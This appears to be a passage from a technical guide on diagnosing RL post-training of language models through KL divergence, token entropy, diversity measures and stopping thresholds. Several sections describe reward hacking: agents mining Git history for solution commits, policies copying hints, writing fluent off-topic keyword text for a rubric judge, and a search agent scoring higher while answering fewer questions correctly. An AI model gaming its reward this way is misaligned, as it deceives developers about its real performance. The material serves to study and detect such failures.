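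As with KL per token, the average doesn't show where in a response the policy is uncertain. In the RLVR setting, *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". Self-checking and error correction also tended to appear where entropy was high. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has 20 such decision points with 1 nat of entropy each and 980 other tokens with 0.02 nats each. Average token entropy is then about 0.04 nats. It falls to about 0.02 if the policy becomes certain at every decision point, which removes alternative lines of reasoning, but it falls by about as much if the policy becomes certain everywhere else, which doesn't remove them.

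### Why policy-gradient updates lower entropy

Suppose the next token is A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. Only A leads to a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.7, so A has an advantage of 0.3, and B and C each have an advantage of −0.7. The update changes each token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to its probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.76, 0.15 and 0.08, and entropy falls to 0.70.

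If only C is correct, the same step gives 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11, and entropy rises to 0.83. But as training continues to reward C, C becomes the most likely token, and each update after that lowers entropy.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule. For a small step, and if the updates for different tokens don't interfere with one another, the change in entropy at a position is proportional to

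−E[ A(a) · L(a) · π(a) ]

A(a) is the token's advantage, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. Entropy falls when an update rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and rises when an update rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one.

The direction of the entropy change therefore depends on whether the policy already favours the tokens that earn reward. Pretrained models usually do. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule in terms of the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. In the paper's RLVR experiments, the measured covariance matched the change in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

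A hack that is common and earns reward concentrates the policy in the same way.

### Training choices that speed up the loss

Reusing rollouts makes entropy fall faster. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. More updates per batch of rollouts, through smaller mini-batches or repeated passes over the data, sped up entropy collapse and generally lowered test performance. Larger batches and groups had only a minor effect. Petrenko and colleagues explain that repeated updates apply the same advantages again, which concentrates the policy further. An algorithm that uses each batch once, such as REINFORCE leave-one-out, usually keeps more entropy than PPO-based methods, but it still loses some if the starting model already favours rewarded tokens.

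Clipping slows the loss of entropy. According to a theorem by Petrenko and colleagues, if clipping keeps every token's probability within 20% of its old value, entropy at that position can fall by at most 20% per batch. At that rate, entropy could still fall to about 1% of its starting value in 20 batches.

The clipping limits need not be symmetric. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the lower limit on a token's probability ratio at 0.8 but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This helps only unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, but a token at 0.9 gains nothing because it can't reach even 1.2 times its current probability. In the experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, these limits kept entropy stable. GSPO, another variant, clips the average ratio over a whole response and also lets it rise slightly more than it can fall.

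Low numerical precision can undo this protection. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16 before it computes the ratio. For a token with a probability between about 0.03% and 1.8%, the rounded log-probability is a multiple of 1/32, so the ratio can be wrong by around 3%. The computed ratio is also too high on average, because the exponential of a symmetric error averages more than 1. Tokens with positive advantages therefore reach the upper limit too early, and tokens with negative advantages reach the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment. Petrenko and colleagues recommend computing the model's outputs and the ratio in full precision. Numerical fixes alone brought their agent to 79% on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and to 71% on the harder one.

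An unexpected fall in entropy may come from the software. Anyone comparing two runs should check the number of updates per batch, the clipping limits and the numerical precision before attributing a difference in entropy to the data or the reward.

### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy in their runs followed a simple curve as entropy fell:

R = −u · exp(H) + v

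R is performance on validation problems, H is token entropy, and u and v are fitted constants. At H = 0, exp(H) is 1, so the curve ends at v − u. In the paper's interpretation, this is a ceiling because the policy gains performance by using up entropy and can gain no more once none is left.

With invented constants u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a policy that starts with 0.3 nats of entropy has an accuracy of 39.5% and a ceiling of 50%. Once its entropy has fallen by 73%, to 0.081 nats, its accuracy is 47.5%, so it has made 76% of its possible gain. This share would be the same for any u and v.

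These percentages match what the researchers observed. According to a 2025 blog summary of the same title, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training, and the policies had made 76% of their eventual gain. The experiments covered eleven open models from four families, trained with GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME. The match is only weak evidence for the exponential form, because exp(H) is close to 1 + H at low entropy and a straight line would give nearly the same result.

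The law comes from runs in which the KL penalty coefficient β was 0 and nothing else kept entropy from falling. The ceiling therefore applies to that training recipe and doesn't limit what the model can learn. Cui and colleagues showed this by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition mathematics exam, the larger model improved by 15.0% and 14.6%.

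The law also doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, since training changes both. Lowering the sampling temperature, for example, lowers the entropy of the rollouts without improving the policy. And because R is measured on validation problems with reliable answers, the curve may not hold for a run with a faulty checker.

### Premature collapse and test accuracy

Entropy collapse harms learning because near-identical responses to a prompt tend to earn equal rewards, which leaves GRPO without a signal. If the policy has settled on a wrong method for some problems, it may never sample the right one again.

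He and colleagues found that faster entropy collapse generally went with poorer test accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, the policy had low entropy immediately on mathematics problems and soon afterwards on code. A temperature of 1 gave lower test accuracy early on but a larger improvement in the end, so a short trial would have favoured the worse setting.

They also tried adding an entropy bonus to the objective, but its effect depended heavily on the training data and the size of the coefficient. So they set a target entropy and had the code adjust the coefficient whenever entropy fell below it. Test performance then improved steadily. The final recipe raised average accuracy on two mathematics exams and a coding benchmark from 43.6% to 57.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 72.8% for the larger one. The recipe included other changes, so these gains don't measure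 the benefit of entropy control alone.

The course of entropy over a run is more informative than its final value. Petrenko and colleagues summed each policy's entropy up to each checkpoint and found that test accuracy rose with this total. Runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well. Policies trained with the entropy-preserving methods could also still learn in a new environment.

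Average accuracy can rise even as entropy collapse leaves the policy unable to solve some problems. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that the policy solves in at least one of k attempts. A policy that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If training makes it always right on 60% of the problems and always wrong on the rest, pass@1 rises to 60% but pass@8 falls to 60%. The reward curve shows only the improvement. Petrenko and colleagues describe higher pass@1 with lower pass@k as a common result of entropy collapse.

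Calibration can also suffer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), another RLVR paper, reports that more severe collapse was associated with worse calibration. A collapsed policy gives its wrong answers nearly as much probability as its right ones, so its confidence no longer helps distinguish them.

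### Falls before and after the reward levels off

Some loss of entropy is the point of training. A policy that has learned how to add should be certain of the sum.

In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) propose using timing to distinguish harmless falls in entropy from harmful ones. Their mathematical model of GRPO summarises the policy by its expected reward. If entropy drops after the reward has levelled off, they consider the drop comparatively harmless because little is left to learn. If it drops while the reward is still rising, the policy has lost much of its variety before it has finished improving, and the expected reward no longer summarises it adequately.

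One study trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with groups of 4 and 16 responses. Token entropy fell in every run. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the strongest signs of concentration, and a substantial share of its prompts eventually gave no learning signal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in reasoning lost the least entropy.

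But the rule about timing comes from the mathematical model, not from a comparison of otherwise similar runs with early and late falls. The finding by Petrenko and colleagues that differences in the last steps hardly matter supports the part about late falls. The part about early falls is hard to use as an alarm, because early falls are normal in RLVR. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, most of the entropy was gone when about a quarter of the gain was still to come.

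A flat reward curve is also ambiguous, since a policy that has stopped exploring stops improving too. If pass@k is well above pass@1 when reward levels off, the policy still finds correct answers that training could reinforce. If the two are equal and many problems remain unsolved, more of the same training is unlikely to help, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint with higher entropy may work better.

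### When entropy rises

Rising entropy can be a good sign, as when the policy discovers that an unlikely token leads to the right answer, but it can also mean that the policy is becoming incoherent. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, a policy that gives 99% of its probability to one sensible token and spreads the other 1% evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 has a token entropy of 0.16 nats, about the same as a policy that chooses between two sensible tokens at 96% and 4%. But a 1,000-token response from the first policy contains about ten random tokens, any of which can derail the reasoning.

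Entropy bonuses make this more likely because they reward any kind of uncertainty. The risk is greatest on prompts where all responses earn the same reward, because only the bonus and any KL penalty then affect the update. He et al. drop these groups of responses from the batch partly for this reason.

Noise in the environment can raise entropy too. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on games and other multi-turn tasks. When they made the environment more random, success fell and the entropy of the agents' reasoning rose. In other runs, too strong an entropy bonus caused instability and a collapse in performance. Reading some rollouts usually shows which kind of rise it is, because random tokens are easy to see.

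### Varied replies that ignore the prompt

*RAGEN-2* mainly concerns what Wang and colleagues call *template collapse*, a failure that leaves entropy high and the text fluent. An agent that solves box-pushing puzzles might write some version of "I should check which boxes can move safely before I act" for every puzzle. The wording varies from one sample to the next, but the reasoning doesn't depend on where the boxes are.

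Entropy misses it because it measures variety within each prompt. Let X be the prompt, including the agent's history so far, and Z the reasoning that the policy writes. Then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the entropy of the reasoning for a given prompt, averaged over prompts, and H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning pooled across prompts. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) is the amount of information the reasoning contains about which prompt it answers.

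Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the policy chooses evenly among four lines of reasoning for each. H(Z | X) is log 4, or 1.39 nats, whether each prompt has its own four lines or all prompts share the same four, so an entropy chart would look the same in both cases. The mutual information between X and Z is 1.39 nats in the first case and zero in the second.

The true mutual information is too hard to compute for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a batch of rollouts. They compute the log-probability of each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch, not just its own. From the log-probability after the correct prompt, they subtract the log of the average probability over all prompts. Suppose a batch has eight prompts, and a text has a log-probability of −40 after its own prompt and −60 after each of the other seven. The difference is about 2.08 nats,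 or log 8, which is the maximum for eight prompts. If the text is equally likely after all eight, the difference is zero.

A simpler version counts how often the correct prompt gives the text its highest probability. Under complete template collapse, this *retrieval accuracy* falls to chance, which is 12.5% with eight prompts and 1.6% with 64. Neither version needs a second model or any new text. Both require scoring every text after every prompt, so 128 texts and eight prompts take 1,024 scorings.

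The researchers trained mostly Qwen2.5-3B, with four RL algorithms, on tasks including puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and code. Without intervention, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and data filters, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, which makes it useful but far from decisive. The correlation for entropy was between −0.11 and −0.14.

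Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts with low reward variance. The reward has only a weak effect on training for these prompts, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus act equally strongly on every prompt, regardless of its content. To test this, they ranked the box-pushing prompts by reward variance and trained four agents, each on a different quarter.

| Prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
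|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The mutual-information score falls from row to row, and so does success, except between the last two rows, where success barely differs. Entropy is nearly as high for the worst prompts as for the best. Training only on prompts with high reward variance raised the agent's peak success on the puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%, and its average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, but with GRPO on a navigation game, the same filter lowered peak success by 3 points.

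One of the paper's comparisons also counts against relying on the measure alone. When the researchers kept all prompts but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, success on the puzzle rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A high score can also mislead, because an agent that copies the positions of the boxes into an otherwise fixed text makes its prompt easy to identify, even if it never uses those positions. Low mutual information is therefore better evidence of a problem than high mutual information is of sound reasoning.

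### Variety over whole responses in chat models

RLVR results may not carry over to chat models trained on human preferences, because the questions these models answer often have many good answers and variety is valuable in itself. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy and lost calibration among these models' known limitations, and notes that entropy bonuses don't always restore variety.

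Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety directly from the text. They compared models with 7 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and after RLHF with PPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 responses at temperature 1 and applied three measures:

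- **Distinct n-grams** counts how many different sequences of one to five words the responses contain, with a correction for length.
- **Embedding distance** converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracts the average similarity between pairs from 1.
- **Logical diversity** uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications mean a higher score.

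The measures detect different changes. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "Tuesday is when we meet" mean the same thing but share few word sequences, so they count as varied only by the n-gram measure. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have similar wording, and often similar embeddings, but contradict each other.

Kirk and colleagues calculated each measure in two ways. *Per-input diversity* compares the 16 responses to one prompt and averages the result over prompts. *Cross-input diversity* takes one response to each of the 500 prompts and compares them. RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. It reduced cross-input diversity less, and only on some measures, but this still suggests that the model had adopted a more uniform style across prompts. The RLHF models also generalised better to new kinds of prompts. For summarisation, the researchers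 used a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, so a penalty of that size doesn't by itself preserve variety.

Token entropy can't replace measures of output diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from that of generated outputs and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. A chart of token entropy alone could therefore fail to show the stage of training at which the responses became alike.

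Comparing the two kinds of diversity during a run also gives a rough test for template collapse. If responses to different prompts are almost as similar to each other as responses to the same prompt, the policy is largely ignoring the prompts. Embedding distance suits this comparison because it averages over pairs, so it doesn't systematically depend on the number of responses. Distinct n-grams would give a misleading result when comparing 16 responses with 500, because larger sets repeat more phrases. As with KL, the prompts and sampling temperature must stay the same across checkpoints.

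## What the three signals show when read together

KL to the reference rises both when a policy narrows its choice of responses and when it starts to produce responses that were rare under the reference. Entropy can separate the two cases because an identity connects it to KL.

### Splitting KL into sharpening and relocation

KL to the reference averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. The average of −log π(y|x) is the response entropy H(π), so

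KL(π ‖ π_ref) = CE(π, π_ref) − H(π)

CE(π, π_ref) is the *cross-entropy* to the reference, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses. It is high when the policy writes text that has a low probability under the reference. Before training, the two models are identical, so the cross-entropy equals H(π_ref) and KL is zero. Later in the run,

KL = [ H(π_ref) − H(π) ] + [ CE(π, π_ref) − H(π_ref) ]

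The first bracket, *sharpening*, is the entropy that the policy has lost. The second, *relocation*, is how much less likely the policy's responses have become under the reference.

Suppose the reference policy gives four common responses a probability of 0.24 each and four rare ones 0.01 each, so its entropy is 1.554 nats. The table shows three policies that training might produce, with all values in nats per response.

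| Policy | Entropy | Sharpening | Relocation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same common response | 0 | 1.554 | −0.127 | 1.427 |
| Gives each common response 0.09 and each rare one 0.16 | 2.040 | −0.486 | 1.907 | 1.421 |
| Swaps the groups: common 0.01 each, rare 0.24 each | 1.554 | 0 | 2.924 | 2.924 |

The first two policies have almost the same KL, although the first has lost all its variety and the second has gained some. The third has moved furthest from the reference without any change in entropy. Relocation is negative for the first policy because it never writes the rare responses, so its text is on average more likely under the reference than the reference's own output is.

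Sharpening can contribute no more KL than the reference's entropy, so in the example any KL above 1.554 nats must include relocation. For long responses, this limit is too loose to help. A reference with 0.3 nats of entropy per token has about 150 nats over a 500-token response, so a KL of 10 nats could come from sharpening alone.

Splitting KL into cross-entropy and response entropy needs no extra computation. The k1 estimator already subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, and logging their averages separately gives both terms. If the policy writes longer responses in the same style, both terms increase, and relocation rises even though the style hasn't changed, so the chart should also show mean response length.

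Neither part measures whether a change is good. A policy relocates when it learns a useful new answer format, but also when it discovers a rare hack. A hack that was already common mostly appears as sharpening. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, about 39% of responses copied the hint before GRPO and 97% did afterwards. A policy could make that change with a KL of only 0.8 nats per response. A hack that the reference used once in 10,000 responses would add about 9.2 nats if the policy came to use it every time.

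In some set-ups, reward and entropy are nearly the same measurement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) covers training without known answers, where a response can earn a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer among the rollouts for its prompt. If five of eight rollouts answer 12, the mean reward is 0.625. If all eight answer 12, the mean reward is 1 and answer entropy is zero, whether or not 12 is correct. Because the two measurements aren't independent evidence, the paper also tracks the reward that the true answers would have given.

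### Joint patterns and their closest lookalikes

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures from one practitioner's RLVR runs, most of which used a few GPUs. The table below combines those descriptions with the experiments in earlier sections. The entries are tendencies, and a single run can match one column and then another.

| Reading | Healthy learning | Reward hacking | Entropy collapse | Numerical instability | Logging bug |
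|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | rises, then levels off | keeps rising, sometimes jumps | stalls | drops suddenly | frozen, or at odds with the rollouts |
| KL to the reference | rises gradually | rises, but little if the hack was common | rises, sometimes spikes | jumps within a few steps | zero, negative or normal |
| Token entropy | usually falls slowly | no fixed pattern | falls towards zero | jumps up or down | often normal |
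| Reward spread within groups | shrinks as the policy solves more prompts | no fixed pattern | falls to zero | erratic | normal or exactly zero |
| Response length | settles | often grows | steady or shrinking | erratic, or at the limit | often normal |
| Held-out score | rises | stalls or falls | stalls | falls | may contradict the training score |
| Closest lookalike | reward hacking | healthy learning | prompts that are too easy or too hard | sudden discovery of a hack | a policy that can't learn, or reward hacking |
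| Reading that separates them | held-out score | held-out score | token entropy | gradient norm | k1, or format errors in evaluation |

**Healthy learning and reward hacking** can match in every row except the held-out score. Rising entropy isn't enough to distinguish them. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training coding agents with GRPO, entropy rose during runs whose validation reward improved. The setting with the best validation reward, 38.2%, had slower and steadier entropy growth than a related setting that reached 33.1%. The report also describes agents that searched a repository's Git history for the commit containing the solution. A held-out test on repositories with their history intact would reward this hack too, so the held-out score distinguishes reward hacking from healthy learning only if the hack fails on the held-out test.

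Entropy collapse produces tied scores within GRPO groups, but so do prompts that are too easy or too hard, even when the responses vary. Verma describes entropy collapse and tied scores in one chapter as the same failure measured in two ways, but in another lists them separately, with different remedies. The separate listing is more useful because if scores are tied while entropy is still healthy, the remedy is to choose better prompts, and raising entropy would not address the cause.

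Numerical instability and the discovery of a reward hack can both make KL jump. A hack raises the proxy reward, whereas instability usually lowers it and raises the gradient norm. Verma saw this instability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their subnetworks for each token. About 10% of the expert choices changed between one update and the next, which made the ratios between old and new token probabilities unreliable. The share of clipped tokens climbed towards 1, and the gradients became undefined in fewer than 50 steps. A wrong setting can cause instability even sooner. Using GRPO's clipping limit of 0.2 with GSPO, which needs about 0.0003, produced a gradient norm of around a million at the first step.

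**Logging bugs** don't all produce the same pattern in the three signals. In one bug that Verma lists, the inference engine fails to load the updated weights after a pause, so the old model keeps generating the rollouts. Reward stays flat and no error appears, so the run looks like one where the task is too hard. The k1 estimate, unlike k3, can reveal the bug. If the reference model is still generating the rollouts while the trained policy moves away from it, k1 averages −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which falls further below zero as training continues.

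A different bug can be mistaken for reward hacking. If training and evaluation format the conversation differently, the proxy reward rises while the held-out score falls. In that case, format errors are frequent in evaluation but absent in training. Another check is to run some training prompts through the evaluation code, where a low score suggests a problem in the code rather than reward hacking.

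### A policy that wrote its own rubrics

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) deliberately continued a training procedure after it had stopped helping. Their policy researches each question with a search tool and writes a rubric for it. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a response's proxy reward is the share of criteria it meets. After a stage of GRPO training, the improved policy writes new rubrics for the next stage.

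Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, went through five stages. The benchmark score in the table is the average of three tests of research and search tasks that were not used in the reward. KL and entropy are in nats per token. A score is extreme if it is 0 or at least 0.99.

| Reading | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
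| Benchmark score | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | none |
| Highest KL | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.742 |
| Final KL | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Final entropy | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Gradient norm late in the stage | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Share of extreme scores | 9.6% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 24.9% | 76.7% |

The usual charts did not reveal the reward hacking in stage 4. Proxy reward was the highest yet, KL was lower than in any earlier stage, and entropy and gradient norm were close to their stage 3 values. But the benchmark score fell by more than half. The policy wrote fluent, off-topic text with the format and keywords that earned reward.

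The final KL was low because each stage started from the previous checkpoint, and KL measured drift from that checkpoint rather than from the original model. Final KL fell from 0.310 to 0.066 while the policy moved away from the original model in four successive steps. Mei and colleagues therefore reject KL as a stopping criterion for this procedure. Each stage also had new rubrics, which changed the reward scale. Part of the rise in reward from 0.24 to 0.66 may therefore have occurred only because the rubrics became easier to satisfy.

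Training broke down in stage 5. Entropy fell to 0.69 by step 4, and at step 20 an unusually large update pushed the policy away from the reference. KL peaked at 0.742 and then declined to 0.055. From step 21 to the end at step 70, the policy loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm was about 0.003, compared with about 0.15 before the breakdown. A zero loss is normal in GRPO, but a gradient norm that small means training had almost stopped.

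The paper attributes the lost gradient to "near-identical outputs" in each group of four responses. Entropy doesn't fit that explanation well. It ended at 1.27, slightly above the reference's 1.17 at the end of stage 4, so sharpening contributed nothing to the remaining KL. Responses can also differ and still tie, as long as they earn the same reward. Mei and colleagues also report random tokens and stray Korean text in this series of runs, so the policy may have been writing varied nonsense that the judge always scored zero. That would account for the high entropy, the low reward and the missing gradient together. Reading a few groups of rollouts from after step 20 would show whether the responses were near-identical or varied nonsense.

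KL declined after its peak because the reward gave no signal and the KL penalty was pulling the policy back towards its reference. The decline could be mistaken for a recovery, but the reference was the stage 4 checkpoint, which had already failed the benchmarks.

Mei and colleagues propose the share of extreme scores as an early warning, because it more than tripled in stage 3, one stage before the benchmark score fell. The evidence for this is weak. In a parallel series with a 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose 2.4-fold, from 2.6% to about 6%. They report that this also triggered their alarm, but their rule requires a share of at least 15%. The measure is also useless for pass-or-fail rewards, where every score is extreme.

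That smaller model also got worse from stage 3 onward, but its proxy reward fell and its gradients stayed stable. Mei and colleagues attribute the decline to limited capacity rather than hacking. The benchmark score fell in both series, but the direction of the proxy reward distinguished them.

### A search agent that earned more and answered less

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One run used a reward with five parts. The policy earned points for a correct answer and for basing the answer on retrieved text, and lost points for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The policy could still earn the points for good behaviour when its answer was wrong.

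At step 500, the policy answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions with an exact match. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the exact-match rate had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of answers drew on retrieved text, and the policy made about one search per question, so it looked efficient and careful. At step 1,302, responses reached the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

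Verma writes that only held-out accuracy revealed the hacking. The size of the fall in accuracy is less certain than its direction, because some of the project's evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. One of these gave 66.7% on the TriviaQA question set, while two later evaluations of the same version with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. A held-out test needs enough questions to distinguish hacking from learning.

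An earlier version of the agent failed differently. With nothing to keep entropy up, token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Rollouts for the same question became alike, so their scores tied and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and reward could still look flat but acceptable. The problem was visible in the entropy chart rather than in held-out accuracy, which had been the informative chart in the five-part run.

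### Whether the curves give early warning

Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs appear in five charts: token entropy, the mean and spread of the reward, KL divergence from the reference model, gradient norm, and the rate of format errors. Verma considers entropy the most predictive.

The evidence doesn't establish this as a general rule. The chapter doesn't report how many failed runs gave a warning, or how many healthy runs would have triggered the same one. Some failures in the book happened too fast for an early warning. When Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. The instability from a wrong clipping limit appeared at the first step. False alarms are also possible, since Verma describes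 low-entropy runs whose validation accuracy was improving.

Verma similarly claims that the search agent's number of turns per question jumps about 15 steps before reward falls. The claim is based on four variants of one method. According to the book's summary, one failed, one was unstable, one ran out of memory and one learned nothing, so they provide little support for a specific lead time. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent's behaviour has to change before its score can.

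Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, claims nearly the opposite, that the reward and KL curves together give no sign of the decline in quality during reward hacking. Bajaj bases this on the experiments of Gao and colleagues rather than on new runs. Those experiments support a narrower claim, that the shapes of the curves don't reveal the decline, because neither curve bends when the gold reward peaks. The level of KL can still indicate the decline if developers have already measured, in a comparable run, the KL at which the gold reward starts to fall.

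Bajaj also lists mode collapse as invisible to the standard training measurements, which the paper defines as loss, reward and benchmark score. That list omits entropy, which many training libraries already log, so the conclusion depends partly on that omission. This objection is weaker against another of the paper's cases, in which a bug in the TRL library replaced per-token probability ratios with their average over the response in one part of the KL calculation. According to Bajaj, the loss and reward curves of affected runs looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

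The two claims mostly concern different failures. Verma counts steps back from when the reward curve breaks, which suits entropy collapse and numerical instability. Bajaj's claim concerns reward hacking, during which the reward curve may never break, leaving no point to count back from. Verma's own five-part run supports Bajaj's claim.

Rising KL can indicate reward hacking when the hack produces text very unlike the reference model's. Verma lists it as a sign of hacks that end in repetitive nonsense. Such text has a high cross-entropy to the reference, and KL is that cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. The sign disappears if the hack was already common in the reference model's output or if the run keeps replacing its reference, as in stage 4 of the rubric experiment. A strong KL penalty also weakens the sign, because training then pushes KL down. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey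 of reward hacking that any metric used as a penalty or a stopping signal comes under this kind of pressure.

Reward hacking can also lead to a collapse, and the charts may then warn of the collapse but not of the hacking that led to it. In Verma's five-part run, an alarm 100 steps before the collapse would have gone off at step 1,202, but held-out accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000.

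## Setting thresholds and deciding when to stop

A chart can serve as an alarm only if someone has decided which values are abnormal and what to do when they appear. These thresholds are hard to copy from other runs because few RLHF papers seem to publish them, and the published ones come from setups unlike most current runs.

### Published KL limits and why they seldom transfer

Hugging Face recommends keeping KL to the reference model between 0 and 10. It doesn't specify a response length for this range, but the example settings on the same page limit responses to 32 tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 models to continue passages of fiction. They steered KL towards a target of 10 nats per response for cheerful continuations, 6 for vividly descriptive ones, and 8 in a test where a sentiment classifier replaced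 the human judges. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), a paper on combining several writing styles, the researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL over 20 because they had seen repetitive reward hacking at higher values.

**Response length** is the most obvious obstacle to reusing these numbers. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 24-token continuations, so a limit of 10 nats per response was an average of 0.42 nats per token. For a 500-token response, the same limit is an average of 0.02 nats per token.

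A KL threshold also depends on the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues measured KL to a pretrained model sharpened to a temperature of 0.7. If the unsharpened model gives one token a probability of 0.1 and the only alternative 0.9, sharpening lowers the 0.1 to about 0.04. A policy that always writes the rarer token then adds 3.2 nats of KL each time instead of 2.3, although its text is the same.

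The meaning of a given KL can depend on the model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports runs with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at similar KL values. The middle size did worst, so one can't estimate a KL limit by interpolating between sizes. Gao and colleagues found that performance peaked at nearly the same KL for two policy sizes, but they kept the reward model, data and algorithm the same.

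The task, the optimisation method and the KL estimator can also shift the number. Copying the penalty coefficient β doesn't avoid the problem, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values.

### Finding a KL budget with a pilot run

A pilot run is a more reliable way to find where the held-out score peaks. It uses the same policy, reference, reward model, prompts and optimiser settings as the main run, and continues until the held-out score has clearly fallen. The held-out evaluator then scores saved checkpoints, and a curve fitted to those scores locates the peak.

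The checkpoints should be evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL per response, because the curve from Gao and colleagues is a function of d. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count, so saving checkpoints at regular step intervals spaces them about evenly in d. Their RL formula for the gain in quality, R = d(a − b·log d), is linear in a and b, so ordinary regression can fit it. The fitted curve peaks at a KL of exp(2a/b − 2).

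The earlier invented example, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, peaks at 20 nats. If a pilot has eight checkpoints, each scored on 400 responses, and scores have a standard deviation of 1, then each checkpoint's mean has a standard error of 0.05. The table compares a pilot that runs well past the peak with one that stops before it. The third column allows two standard errors on either side, and the last shows where a quadratic in d, fitted to the same curve, would place the peak.

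| Pilot | Peak, RL formula | Likely range of the estimate | Peak, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at 64 nats | 20 nats | 17 to 24 nats | 24 nats |
| Ends at 16 nats | 20 nats | 11 to 37 nats | 11 nats |

Both pilots take the same resources to evaluate, but the shorter one hardly narrows the estimate of the peak. The choice of formula also matters much more for the shorter pilot, and Rafailov and colleagues could not tell from their data which formula was right.

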